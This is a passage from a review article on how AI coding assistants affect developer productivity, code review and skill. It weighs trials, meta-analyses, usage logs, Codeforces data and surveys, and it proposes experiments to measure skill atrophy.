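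A replication could ask developers, after each task with AI, how long it would have taken without AI. If researchers randomly assign enough tasks to be done with or without AI, the average estimate should match the average time that the tasks without AI took. A higher estimate would mean that developers overestimate how much time AI saves them, whether or not it saves any. Asking after every task would also show whether developers misjudge individual tasks or go wrong when they sum up weeks of work in a single figure, as the participants in 2025 had to. METR's experience suggests that the main difficulty would be finding developers who will still do half their tasks without AI.

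### Laboratories, companies and open source

Many experiments before METR's trial had found large gains in speed. Becker and colleagues describe one by Peng and colleagues, in which developers using GitHub Copilot were 56% faster at writing a very basic web server in JavaScript. The developers could see the tests their program had to pass, and similar programs were probably common in the model's training data. They also started from scratch, so they didn't need to know an existing project.

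Maier and colleagues, besides their analysis of exam scores, used the same method to pool 16 results from 14 studies of productivity. The average effect was g = 0.33 in favour of AI, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. It depended heavily on where the studies took place:

| Setting | Pooled effect (g) | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 0.73 | < 0.001 |
| Companies | 0.19 | 0.448 |
| Open-source projects | 0.01 | 0.975 |

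An effect of 0.73 means that the average person with AI did better than about 77% of those without it. For companies, the *p*-value implies a confidence interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.7, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate loss to a gain nearly as large as in laboratories. The setting accounted for about 36% of the variation between results. In the trial of security libraries, Copilot saved professionals nearly half their time on the connection task, which also resembles these laboratory tasks more than it resembles a change to a familiar codebase of a million lines.

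The difference may have causes other than the type of task. Nine of the 14 studies measured time, while five counted lines of code or commits (sets of changes that a developer saves to a project's history). Studies with a lower risk of bias also had smaller effects, averaging 0.08 against 0.50 for the others, though chance could explain that difference (*p* = 0.089). With so few studies, the analysis can't separate the influence of setting, measure and quality.

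Maier and colleagues also added the studies one at a time in order of publication and found that the average stayed about the same. They take this as a sign that productivity gains may not come from more capable models. But a running average changes slowly because the older studies still count in full. The analysis also includes no studies published after 2025, so it can't show whether the agents of 2026 save more time.

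Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, asked whether studies find larger benefits when they rely on developers' opinions. They classified 167 results from productivity studies by direction and by whether they came from people's perceptions or from objective measures such as recorded time or number of commits.

| Kind of measure | Positive | Neutral or mixed | Negative |
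|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived (90 results) | 71% | 22% | 7% |
| Objective (77 results) | 55% | 31% | 14% |

This is consistent with developers tending to overestimate the benefit of AI, but it doesn't replicate the 2025 trial's finding. The perceived and objective results often come from different studies, with different people and tools, and they measure outcomes ranging from code quality to collaboration. Wittig and colleagues also counted several results from some papers as if they were independent, and they describe the comparison as exploratory.

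Questionnaires may explain part of the difference. A developer who disagrees that an AI tool has improved her productivity may mean that it made no difference or that it slowed her down. Wittig and colleagues point out that many such questions give respondents no clear way to report harm. Their table also records only the direction of an effect, so a developer who believes she saves half her time but really saves 5% would count as positive on both rows.

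### More code, few extra releases

Companies also want to know how much finished software their developers produce, which a trial of single tasks can't measure. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining their public activity with Microsoft's data on their use of AI. The study compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. The earlier date reduced the risk that the comparison group was already using AI privately.

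Line completion increased the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer raised the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own raised it to 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (finished versions published for others to use) rose by only 30%.

The widely repeated contrast between 180% more coding activity and 30% more releases is slightly unfair, because only the first figure includes agents that work on their own. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for these agents because such agents can't release software directly. The comparable figures, for line completion and interactive agents together, are 140% and about 30%. The gains also clearly shrink between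 writing code and releasing it for interactive agents alone, which increased lines of code by 741%, proposed changes by 65% and releases by 20%.

Because developers chose when to adopt a tool, some of these increases may be due to the start of an ambitious project rather than to the tool. Demirer and colleagues matched adopters with other developers on their activity over the 12 weeks before adoption, and found that the two groups had followed similar trends until then. As a check, they also applied the method to coding tools without AI. These steps don't rule out the possibility that developers changed their plans in the same week they adopted the tool. Release counts can also miss increases in output, since a project that publishes a new version every month may put more into each one without publishing more often.

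The researchers attribute the drop to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between what AI produces and human effort, where a low value means that more of one does little to replace the other. In a simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, this gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

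If code and human work both start at 1, output is also 1. Multiplying the code by 2.8, the increase that Demirer and colleagues found for commits, raises output to only 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it to at most 1.26. But if people also get 30% more reviewing and other work done, output rises to 1.59. In this model, a company whose developers already use agents gains much more by making review faster than by generating more code, provided faster review doesn't let more faults through.

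Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps since mid-2025 across four marketplaces, including the Apple and Google app stores, although SourceForge changed little. But the total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them, and the data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The pattern may help explain why people overestimate their speed. A developer who works with an agent sees code appear several times as fast as before, but the delays come later and may fall to a colleague who reviews the code. If she judges her speed by how fast the code appears, she will overestimate it. This can't be the whole explanation for the 2025 trial, where the tasks were short and the developers themselves reported the time they spent on revisions. Researchers could test the explanation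 by asking developers to estimate separately how much time AI saves them on writing, reviewing and revising code, then comparing each estimate with recordings of tasks done with and without AI.

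## Field records, surveys and case reports

Most of the experiments lasted a few hours, but programmers probably lose skills over months or years. Records of ordinary work cover periods that long. However, the programmers decide when and how to use AI, so it is seldom clear what caused the changes in the records.

### Practice habits on Codeforces

Codeforces is a website where programmers practise on short algorithm problems and compete in timed contests. After each rated contest, the site adjusts each competitor's rating according to how she placed. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Song Yao, a marketing professor, followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 and asked whether those whose practice suggested they were using AI improved less than the others.

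Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from practice submissions. Someone who pastes in a model's solution will often get it accepted on the first try and need few attempts per problem. If the solution fails, they will rarely resubmit within half an hour, because they can't quickly debug code they didn't write. Yao combined these three patterns into one score for each user.

This score may be a poor measure of AI use. Users who started competing after GitHub launched Copilot in June 2021 moved towards these habits, and their share of problems solved on the first attempt rose by about 6 percentage points more than it did for users who started in 2015–2018. But established users didn't change their habits when ChatGPT appeared. Users who started between 2019 and mid-2021, before either tool was released, practised much like the newest users at the same stage of their careers.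 The newest users also had no advantage over the earliest on the easiest problems, where a model is most likely to be right first time. Yao still thinks AI use is the most likely explanation of a high score but can't verify it.

Yao measured skill growth as the change in each user's average rating from before ChatGPT's release to after it, and compared users with similar starting ratings. Most of the active users (5,283) had never appeared on the roster of either of two supervised contests, and they gained 287 points on average. In this group, users with a score one standard deviation higher tended to gain about 18 fewer points, or roughly 6% of the average gain.

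These users still improved. Yao uses "erosion" to mean skill that fails to form, so the study is about skill formation, not the loss of existing skill. The ratings are also an imperfect measure of unaided skill, because Codeforces didn't ban AI from rated contests until September 2024 and still can't enforce the ban.

The relation was strongest among people who had learned with AI available:

| Started competing | Rating points per unit of the score, users not on rosters | Users on rosters |
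|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | −3.8 | −2.7 |
| 2019 to June 2021 | −10.7 | −0.2 |
| June 2021 to 2024 | −23.1 | +13.7 |

This would be expected if some newcomers used AI to solve problems instead of practising. But users outside the rosters whose habits shifted towards the AI-like pattern did not clearly gain less than others, as they should have if the habits themselves slowed learning. The slower growth may instead come from differences between people that have nothing to do with AI. For example, someone who mostly chooses problems she finds easy would pass on the first try and learn little. The score also did not predict smaller gains among users whose best rating was at least 1,800, so the study provides no evidence of harm to more skilled users.

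### Users who reached supervised contests

The other 1,407 active users had reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, or the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school pupils. Contestants at both normally compete in person, under supervision and without AI. Among these users, the score had no clear relation to rating gains. Each additional unit of the score was associated with an estimated 2 points less gain, with an interval from 11 less to 6 more.

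Yao attributes the difference to the qualifying rounds, which also prohibit AI. People who let a model do their practice don't build the skill and fail to qualify. Those who qualify may have used AI for hints and explanations while still doing the work themselves, which would be harmless or even helpful.

The ICPC results offer some support. Among the 67 contestants who had started competing after Copilot's launch, those whose habits had shifted further towards the AI-like pattern tended to be on teams that solved more problems in the finals. A shift one standard deviation larger was associated with about 0.12 more problems solved (*p* = 0.055), where the average was 4.8. Each team has three members, though, so one member's habits account for only a small part of its score.

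The evidence for this explanation is weak. The difference between users on and off the rosters is barely significant (*p* = 0.048) and disappears if the score leaves out quick retries, though it persists among the newest users. More roster users than other users had stopped practising and so dropped out of the analysis (43% against 34%). When Yao included less active users, a higher score predicted smaller gains for roster users too. Contestants also train with coaches, teammates and selected problems, which might protect them regardless of how they use AI.

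Whatever the explanation, employers and teachers can use a supervised test to find out what people can do alone. A good practice record doesn't show this if people can use AI while they practise.

### Two years of keystrokes

If disuse weakens skill, it matters how much code people still write when they use an assistant. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed logs of actions such as typing and pasting in JetBrains' programming editors from October 2022 to September 2024. They compared 400 people who had used JetBrains' own assistant every month from April to October 2024 with 400 who had never used it. JetBrains sells the assistant and employs several of the researchers.

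| Average change from one month to the next | Users of the assistant | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
| Debugging sessions started | no clear trend | −0.46 |
| Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

After two years, users of the assistant were typing about 13,500 more characters a month than at the start. They debugged as often as before, while non-users debugged less. The researchers treat more debugging as a possible sign of faulty code, but it is also practice at finding faults. Judging only by their keystrokes, the users had not stopped practising.

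The researchers grouped people by whether they used JetBrains' own assistant, so "non-users" may have used ChatGPT or Copilot. People who type a lot may be more eager to adopt an assistant, and typing a lot doesn't necessarily take much thought. The logs also end before coding agents became common, so they can't show what happened to people who later handed most of their code writing to an agent.

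Sergeyuk and colleagues also surveyed 62 professionals who used AI. Half said AI hadn't changed how often they edited their code, while 44% said they edited more. Just over half (53%) said AI hadn't changed how often they switched between tasks. The researchers contrast the reports of no change with the logs and suggest that developers may not notice how their work has changed. But they couldn't match the survey answers to anyone's logs, so the contrast doesn't show that any individual developer misjudged their own habits.

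### A company that doubled its changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes each merged per month within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

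The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers proposed an average of 21.2 changes each per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. This figure covers the 564 developers who were active in at least three months.

AI accounts for only part of the increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to estimate what would have happened without it. Developers proposed about 12% more changes when they started using AI, and the gain grew as they gained experience. By April 2026, the main estimate of the gain was 46%. Estimates of the average gain over all the months after adoption range from 14% to 42% depending on the method, and the lowest aren't statistically significant. The average gain was much larger in projects begun since 2022 (44%) than in older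 ones (12%, not significant), which fits METR's finding that AI did little for experts working on mature code in early 2025.

By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its changes as AI-written, so its engineers had AI write far more of their code than the JetBrains users did. Managers increased their output the most, by 86%, and the researchers think AI may have let people who had written little code start contributing again. These managers were presumably out of practice, so it is more important to review their changes.

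But review did not keep up. There were 3.1 times as many changes and only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Reviewers also had more to read in each one, since the median change grew from 35 to 61 lines. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 changes in early 2025, these percentages imply roughly the following:

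| | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19 | 260 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No review by another person | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number without human review rose about ninefold. These records count only reviews by someone other than the developer who submitted the change. She may still have read it carefully, but the records don't show how well she understood what the AI had written.

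When people did review AI-written changes, they don't seem to have approved them carelessly. In a study by He and colleagues, changes labelled AI-written got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. In the eye-tracking experiment, reviewers also spent longer on code they believed an AI had written.

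### Why few reverts are weak evidence of understanding

Two common measures of quality hardly moved despite the thinner review. The merge rate, the share of proposed changes that developers eventually merged, fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat. The share that developers rejected or abandoned therefore rose from 9% to 15%. Even a stable merge rate would be weak evidence of steady quality, because the company had loosened the review that a change must pass.

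A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because it caused trouble. The share of changes that were reverts declined slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that the revert rate misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The decline is even weaker evidence that engineers still understood the code.

Engineers can revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault and traces it to that change. If a change makes a web shop reject discount codes on their last valid day, some customers will pay full price without complaining, and the change stays in place. Engineers who understand less of the code will probably notice fewer such faults, so a loss of understanding could even lower the revert rate.

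Engineers can also repair a fault without undoing the change that caused it, and with agents, such repairs take little effort. The number of bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, while the number of changes of all kinds grew 1.8 times, so fixes' share of all changes was about 44% larger than before. The researchers can't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. Within two weeks of an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature for the same project. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison misses faults that took longer to appear and repairs made by colleagues.

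The revert rate also depends on how many other changes people make. The number of reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, and their share of all changes fell only because the total rose faster. The measure counts the reverts themselves and doesn't show whether AI or a person wrote the reverted code. Changes from the last weeks of the study had little time to cause problems.

Even a perfect count of faults wouldn't show whether engineers understand the code less, because better models and automatic checks can keep faults down even if they do. To find out, the company would have to ask its engineers about the code, as Qiao and colleagues did with ten developers.

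### What engineers report

For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional engineers who used AI, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Ninety-five engineers answered both surveys. The researchers recruited participants largely through their own professional networks, and about half of those in the second survey lived in New Zealand.

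In the second survey, 82% of all respondents said they spent less time writing code with an assistant, and 2% said they spent more. Among those who answered both times, reported time shifted from creating software towards checking it (*p* = 0.006), though no single task changed significantly. Vella and Blincoe call the growing part of the job "supervisory engineering work". The JetBrains logs give some reason for caution about these self-reports, since users of that assistant typed more over time. Both results could be true, however, because people can type more in less time and the two studies followed different people.

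One respondent complained of getting working solutions without understanding why they worked. Another said they had checked facts much more carefully six months earlier. A third had become less sure that colleagues who rely heavily on AI know what their own code does. Others said that they now spent more time checking, or that they never kept code they didn't understand. These remarks show that some programmers worry about no longer understanding their code, but not how common that worry is. The questionnaires also asked about skill development, but Vella and Blincoe don't report those answers in this paper.

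The share of respondents whose top concern was maintainability rose from 3% to 19%. Those most concerned about becoming dependent on the tools reported the largest gains in productivity. Fear of dependence may therefore reflect how much people rely on an assistant and benefit from it, whether or not they have lost any ability.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the study found rising productivity, but also similar concerns about skill atrophy, less collaboration and job loss. Engineers who mainly supervise Claude are in much the same position as Bainbridge's control-room operators. But Anthropic's engineers adopted these tools unusually early, so their experience may not be typical, and a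 survey can't show whether their skills have declined.

Reported worry can't simply be converted into an estimate of lost skill, because people may fear losing a skill they still have or lose one without noticing. In the experiments, students who built a game with an agent noticed that they understood the game less, but developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

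Large surveys mainly measure adoption. He and colleagues report that more than 70% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2026 developer survey used AI daily. Our World in Data points out that anyone can take part in this annual survey and that Stack Overflow promotes it mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so respondents are not a random sample of the world's developers. More importantly, the daily-use figure doesn't show how many respondents delegate whole tasks to AI.

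Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) describes a smaller survey on learning that is somewhat more informative. Only 1% of respondents used AI alone. Most combined it with other sources, and 58% used both AI and technical documentation. Experienced developers still turned to documentation first, while those earlier in their careers might start with AI. The most common obstacle to learning with AI was distrust of its answers, named by 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users. People may come to trust the tools through use, or those who trust them may use them more. These figures don't show how much respondents learned.

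### Failures and their causes

A documented failure can show what happens when somebody approves code they don't understand. The evidence must show that an AI wrote the faulty line, that the person who approved it didn't understand it, and that somebody who did would probably have stopped it. AI authorship alone isn't enough, since people write faulty lines too.

Of the cases described so far, the translation of Bun comes closest to showing that someone's lack of understanding let regressions through. Sumner's account gives good evidence of the technical causes of some regressions, but it doesn't establish that link. Reading the line would probably have been enough to catch the leftover 64. The file missing from the released version is a better candidate, because catching that fault took knowledge of both languages. But Sumner doesn't say whether anyone looked at that line, so the cause could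 just as easily have been a lack of time as a lack of knowledge.

The study by He and colleagues doesn't include incident records, so it can't show whether any of the changes that got little or no human review caused a serious failure.

One engineer in Vella and Blincoe's survey reported that an assistant had got some configuration templates completely wrong, and admitted having been overconfident in its output. The remark doesn't show whether the templates went into use, what harm they did, or whether the engineer would have spotted the mistake by writing them by hand.

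### Whether experienced programmers have lost skill

None of these studies has measured skill atrophy in experienced programmers by testing the same people over time. The Codeforces ratings follow individuals for years, but Yao had to guess who used AI, and the users were mostly still improving. The logs and surveys record activity and opinions, not skill. He and colleagues write that sustained reliance on AI can erode the ability to evaluate and debug code, but the paper they cite for this proposes a conceptual framework.

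*When the Scaffold Stays On* cites a measured decline from medicine. After hospitals introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies, the doctors' detection rate in procedures without AI fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. These doctors already had the skill and, like code reviewers, were looking for something easy to miss. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients who had procedures without AI.

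Results from other kinds of work are less worrying. Yao also describes an experiment in which practising patent lawyers drafted documents with AI for three months and then did a task without it. Senior lawyers outperformed senior colleagues who hadn't had AI, and juniors did about as well on average as juniors who hadn't had it. In a call centre, workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than before it was introduced. They may have learned from its suggestions. Programmers who read an agent's code closely might learn the same way, but those who only check whether the program runs have less chance to.

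An employer could run a similar experiment with experienced programmers. All of them would first take a test without AI, repairing faulty programs and answering questions about unfamiliar code. For the next year, a randomly chosen half would write code by hand one day a week, while the others used agents as they liked. Both groups would then take a new version of the test. Comparing their results would show whether regular practice preserves skill.

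Testing people twice makes such an experiment more precise. If the scores on the two tests correlate at 0.7, the changes in score have a standard deviation √(2 − 2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.77 times as large as that of the scores themselves. With 50 programmers in each group, the confidence interval for the difference between the groups would extend about

2 × 0.77 × √(1/50 + 1/50) ≈ 0.31

standard deviations either way, compared with 0.40 if they took only the final test. That would be precise enough to detect a loss as large as the gap in the Trio trial (0.74), and often one half that size. METR's trouble with recruitment suggests that the harder part would be persuading 50 programmers to give up AI for one day a week.
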